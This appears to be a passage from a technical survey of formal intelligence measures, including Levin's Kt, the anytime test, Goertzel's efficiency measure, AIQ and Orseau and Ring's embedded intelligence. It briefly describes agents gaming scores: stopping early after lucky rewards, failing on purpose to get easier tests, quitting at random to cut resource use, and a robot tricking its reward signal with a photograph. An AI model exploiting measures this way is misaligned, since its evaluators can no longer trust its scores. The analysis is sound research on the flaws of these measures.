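*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* traces the difficulty to the busy beaver function, the longest running time of any n-bit program that eventually halts. This function outgrows every computable function, including 2ⁿ. A tester who draws an environment by tossing a coin for each bit has a 2^(−n) chance of drawing the slowest n-bit program. That chance multiplied by the running time has no upper limit as n grows, so the average running time is infinite. Most draws are quick, and the tester could give up on the slow ones, but in general no program can compute how long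 to wait for a given accuracy.

Kosoy tentatively suggested replacing the universal mixture with its closest approximation under a limit on computing, though she was not convinced this would be conceptually correct. Three other measures deal with time more practically, and they differ in whose time they count.

### Charging environments for running time

The usual replacement for Kolmogorov complexity is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

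Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p, x) among all programs p that print x,

where l(p) is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit. Suppose a 20-bit program prints x in 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, and a 45-bit program prints it in 8 steps. The longer program has the lower total, 48 against 50.

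Kt is computable, unlike K. If some program has a total of 48, any better one must have fewer than 48 bits and finish in fewer than 2⁴⁸ steps, so a finite search finds the minimum. The search can still be very long. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports that the C-test, an earlier intelligence test made of letter series, needed more than 2 trillion program runs to determine the complexity of a 15-symbol program.

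Schmidhuber's speed prior builds the running time directly into the weights:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × Sᵢ(x), summed over phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, and Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over the programs that print x in that phase. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps to print x first does so in phase 20 and contributes 2⁻²⁹ over all phases.

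Filan and colleagues compare Schmidhuber's prior with a related one of their own, in which each program contributes 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x), or 2⁻²⁰ in the example. Schmidhuber's is faster to compute, since it takes only exponential time. But Filan and colleagues can bound the prediction errors of their prior on any data from a process that runs in polynomial time. They knew of such bounds for Schmidhuber's prior only when the data are drawn from a prior like his.

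These formulas change only the weights of the environments, so they still ignore the agent's own computing time.

### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test for any agent, from a chimpanzee to a superhuman program, acting at any speed. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. They wanted to count time because ignoring it would make exhaustive search an acceptable way to build an intelligent system, and building one would look easier than it is.

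They could not draw environments with weights of 2^(−K), because by their estimate the 16 or so environments of up to 4 bits would then have about 95% of the weight. They grade environments by a version of Kt, which is the program's length plus the logarithm of the longest response time in the first n cycles. The limit n keeps this number finite even if response times keep growing, as they may in an environment that checks whether the number of each cycle is prime.

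They also admit only environments that are useful for comparing agents. Each must be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and random actions earn 0 on average. Each must also be reward-sensitive, meaning that the agent's next few actions can still affect its total reward, whatever it has done so far. This rules out heavens and hells, where an agent does well or badly whatever it does. It also rules out draughts with the usual scoring, because a player can reach a position where every move leads to a loss. Giving more points for losing later would make the game reward-sensitive.

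The test then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with an environment of the lowest complexity, which lasts for one microsecond.
2. The agent acts as often as it can in that time, and the examiner records its average reward per action.
3. The next environment lasts half as long again. A reward of 1 raises the complexity level by half, a reward of −1 halves it, and rewards in between change it proportionately.
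4. No environment appears twice. When the test stops, the score is the plain average of the rewards from all environments.

The proportional adjustment discourages agents from failing on purpose to get easier environments. After a reward of 1, an agent needs a reward of −0.67 to return to its previous level, and the two rewards average only 0.17.

Averaging the reward per action creates another loophole, because an agent could act at random until its average happened to be positive and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore ignore the later rewards of an agent that stops early. If it stops after a tenth of the time, only the first tenth of its rewards count.

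An agent that knows the time limit can still exploit this rule. Suppose the environment lasts 10 seconds, the agent takes 10 random actions per second, and each earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the first reward is 1, the agent stops after one second. Only the first of its 10 rewards then counts, so it scores 1. If the first reward is −1, it continues to the end and scores about 0. Its expected score is about 0.5, although it has learned nothing.

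Speed has a large influence on the final score. A test with 50 environments takes about 21 minutes, but the first 35 environments last only about 3 seconds in total. A person who needs a second for each action cannot act in any of those 35 and scores 0 in them. Even with full reward in the other 15, the person would score only 0.3. A program that needs a millisecond per action misses 18 environments and could score up to 0.64.

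Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less in longer tests, but its influence declines slowly. Adding ten environments extends the test to about 20 hours but raises the person's highest possible score only to 0.42. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also allow an examiner who already knows something about the agent to start with longer environments, but the starting time then affects the score.

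They also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. Two agents with the same policy get the same score on this version even if one is much slower. They recommend giving an unknown agent both tests. An agent that does badly on the timed test and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent. They also suggest reporting a pair of scores, one for potential intelligence and one for speed.

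The timed version scores a program together with the hardware it runs on. It counts only elapsed time, so an agent is not penalised for using large amounts of memory or electricity.

### Trials on people and a learning program

In 2011, researchers tried simplified versions of the test. The agent moves around a small network of cells with two simulated characters, Good and Evil. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Each repeats a fixed pattern of moves, so an agent that learns the pattern can stay close to Good.

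Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. In one eight-cell environment, its average reward was about 0.63 after 10,000 steps. Random moves earned 0, and a simple rule of stepping onto Good's cell whenever it was next to the agent earned close to 0.5. An "oracle" that could foresee the characters' next moves earned about 0.83. Over many environments, Q-learning did clearly worse as complexity rose, while the other three were hardly affected. This supports using complexity to grade difficulty, at least for an agent that has to learn.

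The comparison with people was less encouraging. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same kind of test to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. Each person took 350 actions in seven environments, at an estimated 4 seconds per action. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

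The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and attributed its results to the test. They had given the algorithm an advantage by choosing its settings from 400 combinations, each tried in 1,000 sessions. They also suspected that most random environments are too simple to involve social skills or accumulated knowledge. The anYnt project, which carried out this work, lists on its website a paper that proposes a more realistic source of environments, the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

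This trial used neither a clock nor adaptive difficulty. A clock would have widened the gap in the program's favour, because a computer can make 350 such choices in much less than the 23 minutes that people need. Counting time therefore does not make up for a poor choice of environments.

### Dividing by the resources used

Legg and Hutter kept efficiency separate from intelligence. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, combined them in a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. It is "pragmatic" because the tester can give most weight to the goals and environments that matter for a particular kind of agent, and "efficient" because it divides achievement by the computing resources used.

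Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, states the formula in full. For a fixed period of time, it comes to

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × η(Q) × V / Q, summed over environments μ, goals g and amounts of resources Q.

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect. Q is a single positive number that combines time, memory, energy and any other resources, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. If an agent always uses the same amount, each goal in each environment contributes its weight times V / Q.

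Division by Q strongly favours trivial programs. Suppose "always press left" uses one unit of resources and earns an average reward of 0.1, since some environments reward pressing left and others reward every action. A capable learner uses a million units and earns 0.9. The trivial program scores 0.1 and the learner scores 0.0000009. To match the trivial program, the learner would have to use only 9 units. If a better processor lets the trivial program run on a tenth of a unit, its score rises to 1 although its actions are the same. Unless the machine must use some minimum amount of resources, the measure has no maximum.

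For the box with ten prizes, the program that stores the code wins all ten in about 100 steps, and the program that wins only one takes about 10 steps. If Q counts steps, both score 0.1.

An agent can also raise its score by sometimes giving up. The formula multiplies the average reward by the average of 1/Q, so the agent can earn its reward in some runs and save resources in others. Suppose one agent always uses 1,000 units of resources and earns a reward of 1, which gives it a score of 0.001. Another agent tosses a coin to decide whether to do the same work or quit after one unit and earn nothing. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average of 1/Q is about 0.5, so it scores about 0.25, which is 250 times as much.

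Adding a fixed overhead to every program's resources would limit the advantage of trivial programs. But the learner above scores higher than "always press left" only if the overhead is more than about 125,000 units, so the choice of overhead determines which program ranks higher. Another option, which Goertzel mentions, is to treat low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside the agent's other goals. One agent is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

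### The AIQ test

Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned Υ into a test that runs on an ordinary computer, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Its environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under the pointer, read input, write output, and begin and end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance.

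In each cycle, the environment's program has the agent's recent actions on its input tape. The first number it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. Another bit determines whether all rewards are negated. The test runs every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average.

Sampling avoids having to calculate complexity. The test builds each program by drawing symbols at random until it draws the one that marks the end, so longer programs are rarer. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs. If its results vary across programs with a standard deviation of 50 points, for example, 10,000 independent samples give an average with a standard error of 0.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

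Some programs would run for ever, so the test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. It also ends the cycle when a program tries to write more output than it needs, and about 90% of programs then stay within the limit. The step limit removes slow environments altogether, whereas Kt would only reduce their weight. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the results, at least for the agents tested.

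*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* compares six agents. In trials of 100,000 cycles, they finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which scored 0.
- Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning.
- Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
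- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI.

In shorter trials, every learner scored lower because it had less time to learn. The ranking stayed the same except that MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, lost its lead.

When Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments in 2018, he found similar results for the four simpler learners but different values for MC-AIXI. He also found that changing the number of available actions affected the results, whereas Legg and Veness had seen no qualitative difference.

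AIQ solves the verifiability problem for practical purposes, but it limits only the environment's computation and, like Υ, ignores the agent's. MC-AIXI's score rose steadily as it simulated more possible futures before each action, and the test deducted nothing for the extra computation. Legg and Veness ran 10,000 samples for each of the other agents, but not for MC-AIXI, because it needed so much more computation.

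### One number, a budget or two columns

A measure can combine achievement and cost in one number, as Goertzel's does. It can instead fix a budget and score what the agent achieves within it, as in bounded optimality, or report the score and the cost side by side. The choice can change which program comes first. Suppose four programs run on the same computer, with these invented results:

| Program | Time per task | Score | Score per second |
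|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 seconds | 0.30 | 30 |
| B | 1 second | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 2 seconds | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 1,000 seconds | 0.75 | 0.00075 |

Dividing score by time puts A first by a wide margin. A also comes first with a budget of a tenth of a second, but B comes first with 10 seconds and D with an hour. Reporting both score and time rules out only C, which is slower than B and scores lower. It doesn't rank A, B and D, because in any pair of them the faster one scores lower.

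A time budget suits a task with a known deadline, but it doesn't reward finishing early or using less energy. Score per second gives the same result, 0.7, for a program that scores 0.7 in one second and a program that scores 0.007 in a hundredth of a second. Reporting score and time in separate columns preserves the difference and lets readers apply their own deadline later. But the two columns identify the most intelligent program only if one program is at least as good as every other in both.

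Even two columns can mislead if each program has only one entry. Program D might have an answer that scores 0.72 after five seconds, or it might have no answer until the thousandth second. Running each program with several time limits would show which is true.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency. In his definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less experience and less built-in knowledge to become skilled at new tasks. The definition does not include computing steps, so a program that sees two examples and then searches for a year can count as highly efficient. Bennett (2022) objects that Chollet's formal measure is incomputable because, like AIXI, it depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

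Since 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs puzzle tests based on Chollet's ideas, has reported each AI system's cost per task in dollars alongside its score. Dollar costs are easy to compare across very different systems, but they fall whenever computing becomes cheaper, even if the program takes the same steps.

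## Space-time embedded intelligence: the environment runs the program

Every way of counting computation described so far requires someone to choose a time limit, a penalty per step or a test clock. Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper, which also contains their resource-bounded version of Υ, removes that choice by making the agent's computer part of the environment. The environment then determines how far a computation gets and what else it affects. They call the result space-time embedded intelligence and build it in two steps.

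### Moving the code and memory

In the usual set-up, the environment can influence an agent only through percepts. Orseau and Ring begin by placing the agent's code and memory inside the environment, as one string of bits. In each cycle, the current string computes a proposal for the next string. The environment receives the proposal and returns the string that the agent will actually have. If nothing interferes, the two strings are the same, but a power surge may flip some bits or an engineer may install a better program.

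Separate channels for actions and percepts are then unnecessary. A camera image is a change that the environment makes to some of the bits, and an action is a change that the program makes to bits that affect the rest of the world. The agent can also make predictions about its own code, for example that people will soon give it new sensors or a more efficient program. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot do this even in principle. (People could offer a Gödel machine new code under a special protocol, but the machine would still decide whether to accept it.)

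At this stage, an ideal computer outside the world still runs each string to the end and returns the result instantly, so a program is not penalised for needing 10³⁹ steps per cycle, as AIXItl did in an earlier example.

### Handing over the computation

Orseau and Ring then remove the outside computer, so that the laws of the environment turn each string into the next. They suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like its other working tapes.

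Let s₁ be the initial program and s₂, s₃ and so on the contents of the agent's memory at later times. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each next string, given all the earlier ones. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the discount weights γ have a finite sum. The value of a history is then

V(s₁…s_t) = Σ ρ(s_{t+1} | s₁…s_t) × [γ_{t+1} u(s₁…s_{t+1}) + V(s₁…s_{t+1})], summed over all possible s_{t+1}.

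Applying this repeatedly from the start makes V(s₁) the expected discounted utility of everything that happens after somebody installs s₁. The most intelligent program is the s₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(s₁). Actions, percepts and policies do not appear in the formula.

The formula also needs no time limit t, because ρ already describes how fast the agent's hardware runs and what happens while the agent computes. A program that rents a faster computer can then run more steps per second, and its score includes whatever it achieves with them.

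The length limit remains because without it the best program could be infinitely long. At the start, the agent knows nothing about its environment, and a longer program can always contain instructions for more situations. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit leaves finitely many candidates, so one of them has the highest score, as with Q*(n). It applies only to s₁, and afterwards the agent can grow as large as the environment allows.

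### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same local rule. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a working computer from patterns of cells. One pattern, the glider, has five live cells and reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

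The agent starts as a square of √l × √l cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits gives a square of 100 × 100. The programmer chooses which of these cells are live. The surrounding cells may start in any state. The square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders arriving from outside can destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, or the one with the highest discounted utility.

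Suppose the first glider is 100 diagonal cells away, so it arrives after 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step and weights that sum to 1, a heart that lasts k steps earns about 1 − 0.999ᵏ. Five invented designs might do as follows:

| Design | What happens | Heart lasts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | The first glider hits the heart | 400 steps | 0.33 |
| Works out how to block the glider in 600 steps | The glider arrives before the answer | 400 steps | 0.33 |
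| Works it out in 300 steps, but the collision damages its memory | A second glider meets no defence | 1,000 steps | 0.63 |
| Works it out in 300 steps, but sends out a stray glider | The stray hits a nearby pattern, and debris reaches the heart | 2,000 steps | 0.86 |
| Works it out in 300 steps without damage or strays | The heart survives | For ever | 1 |

The last four designs calculate the same response to the glider but score differently because of delay, damage and a side effect. The formula has no term for any of these, and each lowers the score only by shortening the life of the heart. Soares's Heating Up game fits this framework in the same way, since the heat of a long search destroys prizes and so reduces the utility.

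Computation therefore lowers a design's score only as much as it harms the goal. A design that fills half the grid with pointless calculations loses no score if none of them ever disturbs the heart. Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence would divide the design's score by the resources it used. Under Orseau and Ring's measure, anyone who cares about wasted electricity has to include it in the utility function.

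The winning square need not represent its goal, since, as Orseau and Ring point out, the utility function is part of the definition of V and may appear nowhere in the program. The heart can also drift away from the original square, and the boundary between agent and surroundings may soon disappear. If the utility is instead the number of live cells in the entire grid, the best initial square might destroy itself while setting off growth everywhere else.

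### Scoring from the outside

An agent that works out the consequences of its actions faces a regress. The calculation itself takes time and changes the environment, so a complete one would have to include its own effects. Orseau and Ring define the best program as the one that scores highest when every candidate is run in the environment. This does not give the agent a way to resolve the regress. The best program may contain a detailed model of itself, a rough rule for when to stop thinking, or neither, whichever scores highest.

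The definition specifies which starting pattern is best but gives no practical way to find it. Even a square of 10 × 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting patterns. Looking at each one once, at a billion billion patterns per second, would take about 40,000 years. Scoring a pattern also means following it through many different surroundings for a very long time. If ρ is a universal distribution, no program can in general calculate the scores exactly, however long it runs.

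A programmer inside the world has a further difficulty, because the search uses that world's time and matter. If gliders are already on their way, a good square now may be better than the best square later. The measure scores what the programmer installs only from the moment of installation, so it leaves out the resources used to find it. One could include them by treating the programmer as the agent, but then somebody would have to choose the best programmer. Orseau and Ring write that only the process that defines the initial program exercises genuine choice, but the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions.

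### Where the distribution comes from

Soares objects that the measure requires a distribution ρ that already captures our beliefs about the environment, and he considers choosing ρ the hard part. Solomonoff and Hutter's natural answer for an agent outside its environment was to include all computable environments and give simple ones more weight. Soares explains why this answer does not carry over to an agent inside its environment, a problem he calls naturalized induction.

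He asks which worlds to include. Almost no computable worlds contain the agent's program, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain one. He also asks how to score learning when an agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. It is also hard to define a simplicity weighting over "possible realities", especially if they must include undiscovered physics.

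The utility function raises a similar difficulty. If the goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, which Soares defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, calculating u requires finding those atoms in a complete description of the world. That description might be written in terms of quantum fields. Υ avoids this difficulty by using a reward signal, but then an agent can score well by controlling the signal. In Soares's example, a robot rewarded for seeing smiling faces puts a photograph in front of its camera.

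Orseau and Ring largely concede the point about ρ. They recommend a universal distribution biased by everything we know, and admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Their measure is still well defined once ρ and u are specified. The objection is that these two choices largely determine the scores, and the formula doesn't show how to make either one.

In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the framework is too general unless something constrains ρ. For an extreme example, suppose ρ describes a world that copies the agent's string unchanged forever, and the utility is the proportion of bits that are 1. The best initial program is then a string of ones, which gets the maximum score without computing anything, because nothing in the definition requires ρ to treat s₁ as a program. Wyeth and Hutter make a similar criticism in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures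 in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### Luck, sturdiness and position

Even with a sensible ρ, a high score may have little to do with intelligence. In the Game of Life, a seven-cell pattern called an eater absorbs a glider that arrives at the right angle and then restores itself. If all gliders arrive along one path, a heart behind a single eater survives forever and scores the same as a design that tracks gliders and calculates how to block them. In a grid without gliders, an inert heart scores as well as either of them.

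For some utility functions, the best agent is very simple and does nothing we would ordinarily call intelligent, such as modelling the world. Kosoy calls this the degeneracy problem. Υ is less exposed to it because Υ averages over many reward schemes, while V uses a single utility function.

V is an expected value over all worlds, which removes some of the luck, because a square that happens to suit one arrangement of gliders will fail in others. Sturdiness still raises the score, since it helps in nearly every world. Position also still affects it, and the same program scores higher in a quiet corner of the grid than next to a source of gliders. This does not matter when comparing two programs for the same spot, but it makes scores from different places hard to compare.

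The environment can also treat programs differently because of how they are written. Orseau and Ring observe that for each agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. When the environment can read the code, it can give different rewards even to agents that behave identically. For example, a virus that attacks only programs containing a certain sequence of bits lowers their scores, but not the scores of equally capable programs without that sequence.

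One reply is that protecting oneself is part of achieving goals, and that intelligent animals also rely on their skulls for protection. This is reasonable where an agent has to work out how to protect itself, but it does not explain why a rock should rank above a mouse for lasting longer. V measures how much placing certain bits in a certain location helps achieve a given goal. That is what a programmer wants to know, and Orseau and Ring say that their equation precisely represents the aim of people who try to build general AI in our world. Legg and Hutter had a different aim, which was to compare agents across a wide range of goals and environments.

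### Kosoy's three scores

To constrain ρ, Kosoy starts from a tentative model of how the universe works. The model might describe a computer connected to unknown surroundings, or the laws of a cellular automaton with an unknown starting state. She then uses what she calls a quasi-Solomonoff distribution, which is roughly Solomonoff's universal distribution conditioned on the universe having obeyed the model for t steps. When t is large, the distribution assigns a high probability to the model continuing to hold, but evidence against the model can still lower that probability. Kosoy adds that the more complex the model, the less the choice of reference machine matters.

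The agent is some part of the universe's state at time t, such as the contents of a robot's memory. Kosoy treats the program Q stored there as a decision by whoever installed it. Philosophers disagree about how to evaluate decisions, and each decision theory leads to a different score for Q.

The evidential score is the expected utility given that the memory contains Q. It mistakenly rewards programs for being found in good worlds. Suppose a rich world with utility 0.8 and a poor one with utility 0.2 are equally likely, and no program affects either utility. People install Q 90% of the time in the rich world and 10% of the time in the poor one, and otherwise install an alternative program. Finding Q in the memory then makes the rich world 90% likely, so Q scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the alternative scores 0.26.

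The causal score is calculated as if a "divine intervention" wrote Q into the memory at time t, regardless of what came before. Both programs in the example then score 0.5, as they should. But this version fails on puzzles in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice. Suppose a being called Ω fills two boxes before time t. It always puts 1 unit of utility in the second box, and it puts 10 in the first only if it predicts that the agent will leave the second box alone. Writing a program into the memory at time t cannot change the boxes' contents, so the causal score is higher for taking both. If Ω predicts correctly, however, agents that take both boxes get 1, and agents that take only the first get 10.

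Kosoy's own proposal follows updateless decision theory, which evaluates a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also run or predict. She imagines two estimators of utility, each limited to T computing steps. Both receive a full description of the universe's physics, but only one is also given the program in the memory. This extra information makes no difference if T is very large, because both estimators can compute the program from the physics, or if T is very small, because there are too few steps to use it. At some T in between, specifying that the program is Q raises the estimated utility most. With that many steps, an estimator cannot yet predict which program will appear, but it can calculate what each would lead to. Kosoy counts Q as maximally intelligent if, at this T, it is the best program for the sort of universe that gives rise to Q.

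A program either passes or fails this test, and Kosoy left open whether any program passes and how to score those that fail. In later versions she assigned a number to every program for a fixed "robot", an abstract computer with input and output channels. She described these measures as physicalist, in contrast to Υ, which scores a mapping from inputs to outputs. Her 2021 infra-Bayesian physicalism is a more general theory of naturalized induction.

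None of the three original scores includes a penalty for computing time. As in Orseau and Ring's measure, a slow program loses utility only through what happens in the modelled universe while it runs.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

Research in 2025 mostly kept AIXI's unlimited computing power and changed how the agent represents itself. The simplest change is to let AIXI use the universal distribution to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* proves that it can. In an environment that repeats each action back to the agent as the next percept, there are sequences of actions for which the probability the agent gives to the percepts it has received falls towards zero. The probability ordinary AIXI gives them never falls below a fixed positive number.

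The troublesome sequences are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent itself would ever produce one. The universal distribution assigns some probability to no further symbol arriving. They found a partial remedy in rescaling the next-symbol probabilities to sum to 1, which lets the agent learn to predict every deterministic environment in their class. It is an open question whether this extends to random environments. The paper does not count computing time.

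In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) studies an agent that predicts its own actions using a reflective oracle, the imaginary device described earlier. The agent plans only its next action and predicts the later ones. This helps when something can interfere with its choices. In an example Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, planning each time to behave properly, but an agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn that it misbehaves there.

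The same self-doubt can stop the agent from acting. In another example, an agent that swims very well wants to reach a second island. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink. Because it has never jumped in, it may not trust itself to swim, so it stays on the shore and never finds out whether it would. Wyeth stated a theorem that enough trust in itself would make the agent nearly optimal, but later marked the proof as broken and doubted that the theorem is true as stated.

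Wyeth also disputes the Heating Up game. He argues that an approximation of AIXI will learn from experience how its computations relate to heat if it controls which ones its hardware runs, and that the game is unfair if it has no such control. The point is fair for real programs, but Υ still has no way to represent the game. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing. He also sees a risk of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent embedded in a world with limited computing power must itself be limited.

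*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges agent and environment into a single program, a "universe" that produces both actions and percepts. The paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about its own predictions. The main theorems show that universes containing such agents belong to the class that the agents consider, so the agents come to predict one another accurately. Such an agent can cooperate with an identical copy in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

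The paper also proves that, for any fixed number of steps an agent looks ahead, there is some reference machine and some computable environment in which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs. The proof uses dogmatic beliefs like those that Leike and Hutter gave AIXI. Agents that look further and further ahead avoid the problem.

The new inductor comes with a limit on how many questions an agent may ask before each action, but the agent can still compute indefinitely between questions. Agent and environment also take turns, so a long calculation causes no delay. The agents are incomputable and can predict one another consistently only because they all consult the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues this line of research.

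In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, like Orseau and Ring, consider an agent that the environment itself computes. Their example is the Game of Life, where such an agent occupies finitely many cells, so its memory is limited without anyone imposing a limit. They measure the agent's "interactivity", which is the Kolmogorov complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. Interactivity is low for an agent that repeats a short loop, because its future is simple, and for one that acts at random, because its past does not help to predict its future.

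They prove that an agent's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity. For a computable version based on prediction errors, they also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But interactivity does not measure success at any task. By the exact definition, an agent that keeps repeating the same random block of 1,000 bits has an interactivity of nearly 1,000 over its next 1,000 bits, although it learns nothing.

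*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts the agent's computation explicitly. An agent's work includes reading observations, choosing which calculations to make, storing and using their results, and updating its beliefs. For a given task, the measure is the number of bits of extra information the agent would need to reach a required standard within a work budget B. For the box with a secret 40-bit code, an agent that can only try codes, at one step each, needs about 11 bits of the code in advance if its budget is a billion steps. That leaves 2²⁹ possibilities, or about 537 million. With a budget of 2 trillion steps, it needs none. This number depends on B, which somebody again has to choose.
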